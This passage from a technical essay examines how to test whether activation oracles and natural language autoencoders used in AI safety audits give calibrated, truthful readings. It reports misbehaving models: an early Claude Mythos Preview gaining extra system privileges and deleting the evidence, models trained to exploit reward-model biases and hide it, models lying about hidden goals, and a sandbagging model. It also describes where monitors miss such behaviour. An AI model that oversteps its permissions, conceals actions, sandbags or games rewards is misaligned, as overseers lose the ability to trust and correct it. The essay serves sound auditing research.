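All of these diagnostics can miss a change in the mix of inputs that produce an activation. In the four-prompt world, prompts A and B share activation *a*. A makes up 40% of the training corpus, and B, which hides the penalty clause, makes up 10%. Suppose the audited users send prompts in the same proportions, except that A makes up 10% and B makes up 40%.

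| | Training corpus | Audited users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activations equal to *a* | 50% | 50% |
| Correct probability of A given *a* | 80% | 20% |
| Correct probability of B given *a* | 20% | 80% |
| Decoder's probability of B given *a* | 20% | 20% |

The distribution of activations hasn't changed, so the Mahalanobis distances and densities are the same and the MMD is zero. Both prompts still re-encode to exactly *a*, and well-trained decoders still agree with one another. Yet the decoder underestimates the chance of a hidden instruction by a factor of four. To detect this error, the tester needs the texts behind a few activations, not more activations. With ten labelled cases of activation *a*, the tester would expect about two to be prompt B but would find about eight.

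Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make the same point about scientific data in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*. They note that matching the overall distributions of two data sets does not determine how observations relate to the unknown quantities.

Fine-tuning a network can make its decoder wrong on every input without changing the distribution of activations. Suppose the only two prompts are "Approve the payment" and "Refuse the payment", each sent half the time. The base model gives them activations of 1 and −1, and fine-tuning swaps the two. Both activations are still equally common, but a decoder trained on the base model now always returns the wrong prompt. Re-encoding that prompt with the fine-tuned model would reveal the error, because it would produce the opposite activation, but re-encoding it with the base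 model would reproduce the observed activation exactly.

### Unusual activations that a decoder reads correctly

An alarm does not prove that the output is wrong. For example, De Schamphelaere and colleagues' decoder rescales every vector to a fixed length before decoding it, so multiplying an activation by ten would make it extremely unusual by Mahalanobis distance but would not change the output.

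Decoders can also read some vectors that no text produces. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built steering vectors for 334 concepts by subtracting average activations. The decoder had not been trained on vectors of this kind. A language model then read eight of the decoder's texts and chose the concept from ten options. It chose correctly 95.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% when given texts from a corpus search instead.

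Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested NLAs on word analogies by adding and subtracting activations, as in "king − man + woman". The resulting descriptions named the expected answer 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. When descriptions of the third word's activation alone never named the answer, descriptions of the combined vector still named it 77% to 82% of the time. They still think differences between two models' activations are probably outside the NLAs' training distribution, because subtraction removes the component that all of a model's activations share.

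A decoder that succeeds on one unfamiliar kind of vector may fail on another. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also trained small add-ons that made a model release a hidden phrase in response to a trigger, and gave the decoder the direction that each add-on used to detect its trigger. The decoder had not been trained on any of these directions. It named the trigger in 69% of samples when the trigger was a theme such as Norway or dogs, but in none when it was a three-digit code. An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to test the decoder on similar vectors whose meaning the tester knows.

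### Methods designed for misspecification

An auditor who can run the network can adapt the decoder to new texts and fine-tuned models simply by generating new pairs of inputs and activations and training it further. Real labelled data is scarce for scientists, so they have developed more elaborate methods. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, for example, corrects a posterior with a small set of real observations whose true parameters are known. Methods that need no labels are more relevant when someone supplies activations without the prompts or the weights.

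One option is to model the error between simulated and real observations. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) assumes that this error is Gaussian, and fits its size and shape to unlabelled real observations while training the posterior. The method improved calibration on the paper's benchmarks, but it relies on the error model being able to explain the mismatch, and it does not guarantee coverage.

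The assumption that errors are centred on zero seems a poor fit for fine-tuning, which can move activations consistently in one direction. In the Gaussian example, suppose fine-tuning adds 2 to every activation. The original decoder's 90% interval then contains the true value only about 3% of the time. An error model centred on zero can account for the shift only by adding a variance of 4 to the noise. This restores coverage to about 90% but makes the interval twice as wide as necessary. If the shift lies along the direction for a concealed word, the decoder would learn to treat the evidence for that word as noise.

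Unsupervised domain adaptation instead trains a network to produce similar internal summaries of simulated and real data. This would work well for the constant shift of 2 if the mix of texts stayed the same. But Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) found in a systematic evaluation, *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, that the alignment can fail when the prior is wrong.

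In the Gaussian example, if the new inputs really do have mean 6, aligning the two distributions subtracts 6 from every activation. The decoder's average estimate becomes 0, which is off by 6. Without adaptation, it would be off by only 1.2. New kinds of text change the prior, so this method may be harmful in the situation where an auditor is most likely to want it.

Jang and colleagues try to preserve the information that alignment can destroy. They translate simulated observations into the style of real ones and back, and train the translation so that the original parameters remain recoverable. This improved inference on a simulated pendulum and on physical experiments with a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. The method assumes that the translated data and their parameters have the same joint distribution as the real data and theirs, which unlabelled data can't confirm. In the payment example,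 leaving every activation unchanged would match the two distributions and preserve all the information, but the decoder would still give the wrong answer every time.

The method in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) seems to suit activations better. A correct posterior gives every possible text the same importance weight, so training penalizes variation in the weight's logarithm on unlabelled data. In a test with a two-dimensional Gaussian model and a shifted prior, the method gave large improvements with as few as four unlabelled observations, while two domain adaptation methods and one that trains on noisy data failed.

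This loss requires a likelihood that scientists often can't compute, but for activations, a tester who has the weights can compute it by re-encoding. The loss still uses the assumed prior, so it can be used to train a decoder to apply that prior correctly to unfamiliar activations, but not to detect that the prior is wrong. It would leave the 80:20 split between prompts A and B unchanged. For long texts, it would also require a good estimate of *p*(*x*). Nobody appears to have tried this loss on a decoder.

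Further training can still make descriptions of subtracted vectors more useful. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained NLAs on differences between Taboo models and their originals, rewarding them for naming the secret word. On models whose words were not used in training, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

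## Testing decoders that write answers or descriptions

Auditors mostly use activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which write answers about an activation or descriptions of it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that developers commonly use NLAs to examine models before release. Neither tool generates inputs that fit the activation, so a tester can't rank the true input among samples, but can check whether an answer is correct or whether each claim in a description is true.

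### How activation oracles learn to answer

To give an oracle activations along with a question, Karvonen and colleagues put placeholder tokens before the question and add one activation to the oracle's own internal vector at each placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *h* is the oracle's vector and *v* is the activation. This keeps the direction of *v* but discards its length.

The oracle learns from about a million training examples of three kinds. Some ask about the instructions a model received at the start of a conversation. Others are yes/no questions from seven classification data sets, such as whether a review is positive. The third kind, which needs no labels, asks for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours of computing on an H100 processor.

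The training uses the ordinary next-token loss, so an ideal oracle, like an ideal input generator, samples from the posterior given the activations. In the four-prompt world, an ideal oracle given activation *a* and the question "Does the user want to hide anything?" would answer "yes" in 20% of its samples. This holds only for the mix of texts and questions used in training. The secret-word task is well outside that mix because the training includes no activations from a fine-tuned model.

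Even a calibrated oracle can give many false answers. If the activations leave 20 words equally likely, it will pick one at random and be wrong 95% of the time. A user can see this uncertainty only by asking again and getting a different word.

### Reliability curves, ECE and AUROC

To draw a reliability curve, a tester sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated tool's curve follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

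ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total.

Suppose an oracle gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 right, and gives 40 answers with 30% confidence and gets 12 right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high in the first bin and matches its accuracy in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

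AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the oracle had stated 70% instead of 90%, the ECE would fall to zero but the AUROC would not change, because confidence would still rank the answers in the same order.

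For yes/no properties, a reliability curve checks the same probabilities as a rank test but without random tie-breaking, so it is better suited to rare properties. If the decoder gives a property zero probability but 4 of 400 true inputs have it, the bin at 0% shows the error immediately.

The ECE cannot detect when a tool ignores the activation, and neither can a rank test that uses only the text. An oracle that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so a tester should report both.

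Small tests also inflate the ECE. With ten equally filled bins, a perfectly calibrated tool has an expected ECE of about 0.10 on 100 independent answers and 0.013 on 6,000.

### Four oracles and twenty secret words

Torrielli and colleagues compared five methods of estimating confidence in an oracle's answers, using oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. For each model, they used 20 copies, each fine-tuned to hide a different secret word. They gave every copy 100 prompts, passed the oracle the activations at the last ten tokens of each prompt, and asked it for the secret word in three ways. This produced 6,000 samples per method and oracle.

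| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word in one generated answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Share of the most common answer among 20 samples at temperature 1 | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
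| Forced choice among the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence numbers that the oracles write don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and on Qwen3.6-27B it was more confident on average when it was wrong. In one example where the secret word was "blue", the Qwen3.6-27B oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer, while agreement among samples gave the correct answer 75% and the incorrect one 10%. The oracle's probabilities for the five confidence labels are more informative than the written numbers, even though "very high" is nearly always the most likely label.

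Forced choice scores each candidate word and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It does well because at least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, with the oracles writing things like "secret" or "password" instead. In those cases, forced choice found the right word 32% to 48% of the time. For every oracle, at least 90% of the most confident half of its forced-choice answers were correct.

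Forced choice adds the information that the true answer is on the list. An auditor looking for an unknown objective rarely has a list that is certain to include it. If the true answer is missing, the method still has to choose a wrong answer, and may do so with high confidence. The experiment did not test this case.

The free-text results also depend somewhat on the list, because the researchers took the first of the 20 listed words to appear in an output as its answer. An auditor without the list could not do this.

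### Agreement as a test of the sampler

Of these tests, agreement among answers sampled at temperature 1 most directly checks whether an oracle samples from the posterior, because it uses the oracle's own samples. If the samples follow the posterior, the share that name a word estimates the probability that the word is correct, however the oracle phrases its answer. The token probabilities of one answer cover only one phrasing. A written confidence is separate text, and nothing in the training links it to how much the samples vary.

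The ECE for agreement was 0.06 on Qwen3-8B, 0.13 on Gemma-3-27B, 0.15 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.18 on Gemma-2-9B. Raising the temperature reduced the ECE on the last three. A higher temperature makes samples agree less, so these oracles were probably overconfident.

Part of the error comes from the method, though, because the most common of 20 sampled answers usually appears more often than its probability would predict. If 20 words are equally likely and the oracle samples perfectly, the most common word makes up about 16% of the samples on average but is right only 5% of the time. The problem is worse with fewer samples. On Qwen3-8B, the ECE rose from 0.057 with 20 samples to 0.240 with three.

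Drawing one extra answer solves this. If the oracle is correct, the truth and the extra answer are both draws from the same posterior, whatever the first 20 samples were. The two should therefore match the top answer equally often in every confidence bin. The rank test uses the same exchangeability argument, which holds for any number of samples.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, filter answers by agreement between repeated samples. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least 80% of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but it left only 19.4% of the cases and discarded roughly 60% of the correct answers. An auditor who wants a few reliable leads may accept this loss, but a missing answer is very weak evidence that a model has no secret.

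### What five labelled words can fix

Torrielli and colleagues also tune the sampling temperature on a few models whose secret words they know, choosing the temperature at which average agreement on those words is closest to accuracy. With five labelled words, this reduced the ECE on the other words from 0.135 to 0.124 on Gemma-3-27B. The best temperature they tried for that model gave 0.117.

This tuning assumes that the labelled words are about as easy to read as the word the auditor is looking for. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy ranged from 12% for "rock" to 83% for "moon". With that much variation, the average accuracy on five random words has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the tuning target is quite uncertain. Matching the averages also doesn't ensure calibration at each level of confidence.

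The variation between words also limits how precisely anyone can measure an oracle's performance, because the 6,000 samples involve only 20 words. Qwen3-8B's accuracy of 40% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points when used to predict accuracy on new words. Treating the samples as independent would give a standard error of 0.6 points. The ranking of the methods seems more reliable, since the main comparisons came out the same way in at least 98% of resamples that kept each word's samples together.

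Corrections fitted to more data can fail on new words too. Torrielli and colleagues applied Platt scaling, the S-shaped correction, to agreement on Qwen3-8B. The ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.024 when they fitted and tested the correction on random halves of the samples, but rose from 0.061 to 0.094 when they fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten. On Qwen3.6-27B, the same correction reduced the ECE on new words from 0.145 to 0.012.

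An auditor could create similar test cases by fine-tuning copies of a model to hide known facts. The resulting calibration would apply to a real hidden objective only if the oracle recovers that objective about as easily as the facts hidden in the test copies.

### Generic answers and reconstructed text

Secret words make grading easy, but auditors usually ask broader questions. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked oracles what a model was uncertain about as it worked through mathematics, physics and logic problems. A language model classified 49.4% of the answers as generic. A typical generic answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of most such problems. More specific answers were often wrong. For a puzzle about melting ice cubes, the oracle's answer mentioned the number of eggs laid by two hens.

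Generic answers can be well calibrated for the same reason the prior is. A tester should therefore also ask the oracle the same questions without activations and measure how much the activations improve its predictions. In experiments on politically censored topics, Jakkli and colleagues got comparable or better answers without activations, because the oracle had already learned the facts.

A correct answer may also come from reconstructing nearby text, which the oracle's training rewards. If the word "modular" appears just before the activation, an oracle can report that the model is thinking about modular arithmetic just by recovering that word. To test for this, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model either a complete problem or one with a key fact missing, then recorded activations at words they had forced to be identical in both versions. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict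 on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. The activations at those words may have contained little trace of the difference.

Results on other safety-related questions are mixed. Jakkli and colleagues found AUROCs of at most 0.60 when they asked whether a user's opinion had swayed an answer, using 20 prompts. On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance, but an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle nearly always answered "no", but it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), two newer oracles averaged AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.82 on five safety evaluations, including one for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). These figures don't show whether the oracles are well calibrated.

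Bauer and colleagues trace some of the vagueness and guessing to training questions whose answers are hard to find in the activations. Training on such questions with the ordinary loss leads an oracle to sample from the prior over answers, so users would see made-up answers stated confidently. They replaced these with questions about the next part of a model's reasoning, written to be answerable from the activations but hard to answer from the preceding text alone. This raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. They also found that giving the oracle more activations steadily reduced false answers.

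Zhao and colleagues take another approach. They reconstruct a text from the activation without using the question, then have a separate model answer the question from that text. On clinical summaries, this method invented patient names far less often than oracles trained on questions and answers did. Testers can also apply the rank and coverage tests to the reconstructed text.

### How natural language autoencoders learn to describe

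A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can describe an activation without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues start both models, the describer and the reconstructor, as copies of the target network.

The first stage is ordinary training on examples. A language model summarizes the text before each activation, focusing on what would help predict the next words. The describer learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. By the next-token argument, a perfect describer at this stage would sample from the posterior over summaries. When the stage ends, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

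The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The describer writes several descriptions of each activation and receives more reward when the reconstructor's squared error is lower. A penalty discourages the describer from moving too far from its starting distribution, and the reconstructor continues to train on the new descriptions. The variance explained rises to 60–80%.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design, cycle-consistent activation oracles. These also convert activations to text and back, but their describer first learns to answer questions and predict nearby tokens.

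### Why reconstruction counts the activation twice

We should not expect reinforcement learning to leave an NLA calibrated, even if the describer starts out perfect. The papers on NLAs do not make the following argument, so it deserves more scrutiny than their published results.

Let π₀(*z* | *h*) be the probability that the starting describer gives to description *z* of activation *h*, and let π(*z* | *h*) be the new probability. Hold the reconstructor *R* fixed, and write *e*(*h*, *z*) = ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² for the reconstruction error. With a penalty of strength *β*, training maximizes

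−E[*e*(*h*, *z*)] − *β* KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average is over descriptions from π, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Now define

π\*(*z* | *h*) = π₀(*z* | *h*) exp(−*e*(*h*, *z*)/*β*) / *Z*(*h*),

where *Z*(*h*) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

*β* log *Z*(*h*) − *β* KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore the starting describer's distribution times exp(−error/*β*), rescaled to sum to 1.

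If the starting describer samples from the correct posterior, Bayes' theorem gives π₀(*z* | *h*) ∝ *p*(*z*) *p*(*h* | *z*), and so

π\*(*z* | *h*) ∝ *p*(*z*) *p*(*h* | *z*) exp(−*e*(*h*, *z*)/*β*).

The last two factors both favour descriptions that fit the activation. Lek and colleagues point out that the reconstruction reward is a log-likelihood, apart from scale and a constant. The optimum therefore treats one activation as if it were two independent observations with the same value.

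In the Gaussian example, the correct posterior has a precision of 5, with 1 from the prior and 4 from the observation. Counting the observation twice raises the precision to 9, so the standard deviation falls from 0.447 to 0.333. The 90% interval then contains the true value only about 77% of the time.

With a weak penalty, the distortion can be much larger. Suppose the starting describer gives a vague but true description 60% of the time and a specific but false one 40% of the time, and the false one has a reconstruction error 0.05 lower. With *β* = 0.01, the optimal describer gives the false description 99% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing use a coefficient of 0.01, but their training also rescales the rewards within each group of descriptions, so the penalty's effective strength varies between activations.

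Real training stops well before this optimum, and the reconstructor changes during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the reward, which replaces the exponential factor with the error raised to the power −1/*β*. These details change the strength of the effect, but the activation still counts twice.

The penalty could instead keep the describer close to a language model that never sees the activation, as in at least one cycle-consistent oracle. The optimum would then be *p*(*z*) exp(−*e*/*β*), which counts the activation only once. This is a proper posterior, but for an artificial process in which a language model writes a text and the reconstructor turns it into a noisy activation. A describer calibrated for that process could still make false claims.

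### False claims in descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such false claims, or confabulations, in an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran it on ordinary text, then had a smaller model extract the checkable claims from its output and judge them against the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and false claims were usually still related to the text. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real historical source that the passage did not mention.

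They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several positions. Recurrence is only a rough guide to truth, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and can lead the NLA to the same mistake.

The reconstructor is an even weaker check. The reconstruction worsened more on average when the researchers deleted true claims than when they deleted false ones, but the results for individual texts were noisy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes "grounded but false" claims, which are untrue even though the reconstruction depends on their wording. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a sentence can identify an activation without describing it correctly, much as a wrong name can still identify the right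 person.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In one description, an NLA gave three different wrong versions of a singer's real name. In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims lacked support in the text or contradicted it. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable because they used different models and judges, and Lek and colleagues also count claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts.

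Lek and colleagues suggest replacing the reconstructor with one that models the whole distribution of activations fitting a description. With their version, Flow-NLA, 61% to 73% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% to 84% for their standard NLAs. The new reward is a better likelihood, but it still multiplies the distribution of a describer that has already seen the activation.

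### Testing claims one at a time

A false-claim rate does not tell an auditor which claims to believe. To find out whether repetition across samples can provide that, a tester could use the following procedure, which combines parts of the published evaluations:

1. Take one activation from each of many held-out documents, and keep the text up to that token.
2. Draw 20 descriptions of each activation at temperature 1.
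3. Have a language model split the descriptions into single claims without seeing the source text. As Bazzani and Mossing do, separate claims about the text so far from predictions about what follows and from claims that nobody can check.
4. Score each claim by the share of the other 19 descriptions that also make it.
5. Have a judge compare each claim with the source and quote the passage that supports or contradicts it, as Lek and colleagues require.
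6. On half of the documents, fit an increasing curve that converts scores into probabilities of being true. On the other half, draw the reliability curve and compute the ECE and AUROC, using the variation between documents for the standard errors.

The fitted curve is necessary because a description can leave out a claim without denying it. If every text is in English but only 5% of descriptions mention this, the claim has a score of 5% and a probability of 100%. If there are enough claims, the tester should also fit separate curves for themes and details, since the same score may correspond to a different probability for each. A curve fitted to claims about the text may be wrong for claims about what the model believes.

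The judge's mistakes can distort the measured calibration. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of true claims and 15% of false ones. If a tool is perfectly calibrated, the judge accepts 91% of the claims it makes with 95% confidence and 19% of those it makes with 5% confidence. The calibration curve becomes too flat, so the tool looks overconfident about likely claims and underconfident about unlikely ones.

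To correct for this, the tester can check a random sample of the judge's verdicts by hand. If the judge accepts a share *s* of true claims and a share *f* of false ones, and accepts a share *o* of all claims in a bin, the corrected share of true claims is

*t* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For example, if the judge accepts 50% of a bin, the corrected share is (0.50 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15), or about 44%. With 100 true and 100 false claims checked by hand, the standard errors of the two acceptance rates are about 2 and 4 percentage points. The rates may differ between bins, because false claims that recur often are likely to be more plausible. Bauer and colleagues had trouble getting a language model to grade oracle answers reliably, even with explicit instructions, so the tester should measure the judge's error rates.

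As a separate check for generic claims, the tester can give the judge each description with the text of a different document and count how many claims still pass. A harder version, from Lek and colleagues, uses two similar texts that differ in one important way, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the loan of a book will fit both.

None of this detects omissions. In the four-prompt world, an NLA that always wrote "The user wants a summary of a contract" would make only true claims about prompts A and B but never reveal the request to hide the penalty clause. The tester should therefore also write a list of questions before seeing any descriptions, have a model estimate the probability of each answer from the descriptions alone, and test those probabilities in the same way.

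### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by changing the reward. They trained three existing NLAs for 50 more steps, adding a reward from a language model that compared each description with the text and with sampled continuations. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text, but made the NLAs less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

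More accurate claims may not be better calibrated, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a describer gains one point for a true claim and loses one for a false claim. It then gains on average from any claim that is more than 50% likely to be true. If an activation leaves a 60% chance that a document is a contract and a 40% chance that it is a lease, a calibrated sampler writes "contract" in 60% of samples and "lease" in the rest, and is right 52% of the time. A describer that maximizes the reward writes "contract" every time and is right 60% of the time, but its samples all agree, so repeated sampling no longer reveals the uncertainty.

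Jakkli and colleagues propose explicitly training oracles to express uncertainty. One way would be to have the oracle write a probability *p* with each claim, and penalize it by (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For the contract, writing 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, while writing 100% gives 0.40. The average is lowest when the stated probability is correct. The oracle would also need a separate reward for making claims, because otherwise it could avoid the penalty by writing only things that are certain to be true.

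## Using the results in a safety audit

An auditor can use a decoder to find leads, or to support a verdict such as "this model has no hidden objective". A false lead wastes some time, but the auditor will usually drop it after looking at the transcript, the training data or the model's behaviour. To be useful for finding leads, the decoder needs to rank real problems above false ones, and AUROC measures how well it does this. Torrielli and colleagues argue that when an auditor doesn't know what the hidden objective might be, a good ranking matters more than calibrated probabilities.

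A verdict depends on the probabilities themselves. Suppose that 10 of 200 transcripts involve concealment, and a decoder gives a probability of 99% to those ten and 90% to the rest. An auditor who starts with the highest probabilities will read all ten first, but adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of about 181 cases. To conclude that nothing is wrong, the auditor also needs to know the decoder's miss rate, the share of real problems that it fails to reveal.

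### How auditors use decoders now

In most published uses, researchers use these tools to look for leads. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before it began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. These examples were the evidence for the cause, so the NLA's calibration didn't matter much.

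The researchers came closer to a conclusion in another case, where they rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features affect an output, confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, but they did not test whether it had planned to deceive.

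Later audits have used NLAs to make claims about models' motives. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA's output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Auditors can confirm from the transcript that the model deleted something, but not why it did so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, an auditing game in which an AI agent investigates a deliberately misaligned model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its makers had trained it on fictional documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The agent won if its report established that the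 target knew it was exploiting known biases. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is good evidence that NLAs can supply leads, although the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights may already have held some of the secret. It is very weak support for clearing a model, because at least 85% of the investigations missed a motive known to be there. If an auditor's prior probability of such a motive is 10%, a failed investigation that had a 13% chance of finding one lowers it to 8.8%. Ten failures would lower it to 2.7% if they were independent, but they may all miss the motive for the same reason. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on a later layer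 of the same model, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less complete record of its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When a monitor selects transcripts for people to read, they can check what it flags, but if they stop reading the other transcripts, they are relying on the monitor alone to rule out problems in them.

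### Rare harmful inputs

Average calibration is almost no evidence of calibration on rare cases. Suppose a test uses 10,000 held-out pairs, 10 of which contain harmful requests, and the decoder's 90% sets miss all ten. A correct decoder would typically cover about nine, so the misses lower measured coverage by about 0.09 percentage points, which is too small to detect when the standard error is 0.3 points.

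The remedy is stratified testing, in which the tester collects enough cases of each important kind and reports the results for each kind separately. The tester first defines what counts as a miss, for example when none of 20 samples contains a harmful request. The table shows how many independent harmful cases the tester then needs to rule out a given miss rate with 95% confidence.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
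|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If one input in 1,000 is harmful, finding 300 harmful cases by random sampling would take about 300,000 pairs. Collecting or writing harmful inputs directly is much easier, since each needs only one pass of the target network. But 300 rewordings of the same request would provide far less information than 300 separate requests, and invented requests may be easier to detect than real ones.

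The miss rate does not measure calibration, because the tester chose the cases by their text. Even a perfect decoder, which gives prompt B a probability of 20%, will omit it from all 20 samples in 1.2% of cases. To check calibration, the tester can plot a reliability curve for the decoder's probability of harm, using both harmful and harmless cases. If the test set contains extra harmful cases, the tester must first weight them down to their share of the corpus.

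Results can differ widely between strata, so an average can hide a failure in one of them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used a pre-release activation oracle on eight models trained to have hidden goals. The researchers removed the model's reasoning from the conversation, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer "Yes", which would be a lie if the model had denied its goal. They set a separate threshold for each model to give a false-alarm rate of 2%. The oracle flagged between 13% and 99% of the lies from each of seven models, but only 18 of 282 (6%) from the eighth, math-sandbagger.

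### Base rates

How much a flag should worry an auditor depends on how common the problem was to begin with. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a flag when the problem is present, divided by its probability when the problem is absent. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

| Likelihood ratio | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 100 | Prior of 1 in 10 |
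|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 25% |
| 50 | 5% | 34% | 85% |
| 500 | 33% | 83% | 98% |

These ratios are realistic. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the oracle in *Telling FIBS* had a likelihood ratio of about 50 on the model where it performed best and about 3 on math-sandbagger. An auditor testing a new model doesn't know which ratio applies.

The absence of a flag is also evidence. If the prior probability of a lie is 10%, the lack of a flag would lower it to about 0.1% on the model the oracle reads best, but only to 9.6% on math-sandbagger.

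Evidence from a different method multiplies the odds again if the two methods make independent errors. A decoder with a likelihood ratio of 50 and a behavioural test with a ratio of 10 together multiply the odds by 500. This is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice to corroborate NLA findings with independent methods. Ten similar descriptions from neighbouring tokens do not count as ten pieces of evidence, because their errors are not independent.

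If a decoder gives probabilities instead of flags, they already include a base rate, the one in its training corpus. An auditor with a different base rate in mind has to replace it. Write *p* for the training prior and *p*₂ for the auditor's prior. For any text *x*,

*p*₂(*x* | *z*′) ∝ *p*(*x* | *z*′) × *p*₂(*x*) / *p*(*x*).

Each sample from the decoder therefore gets a weight of *p*₂(*x*) / *p*(*x*). The audited users in the section on unfamiliar activations send prompt A 10% of the time instead of 40%, and prompt B 40% instead of 10%. The weights are 0.25 for A and 4 for B, which change the decoder's 80:20 split between A and B to the correct 20:80.

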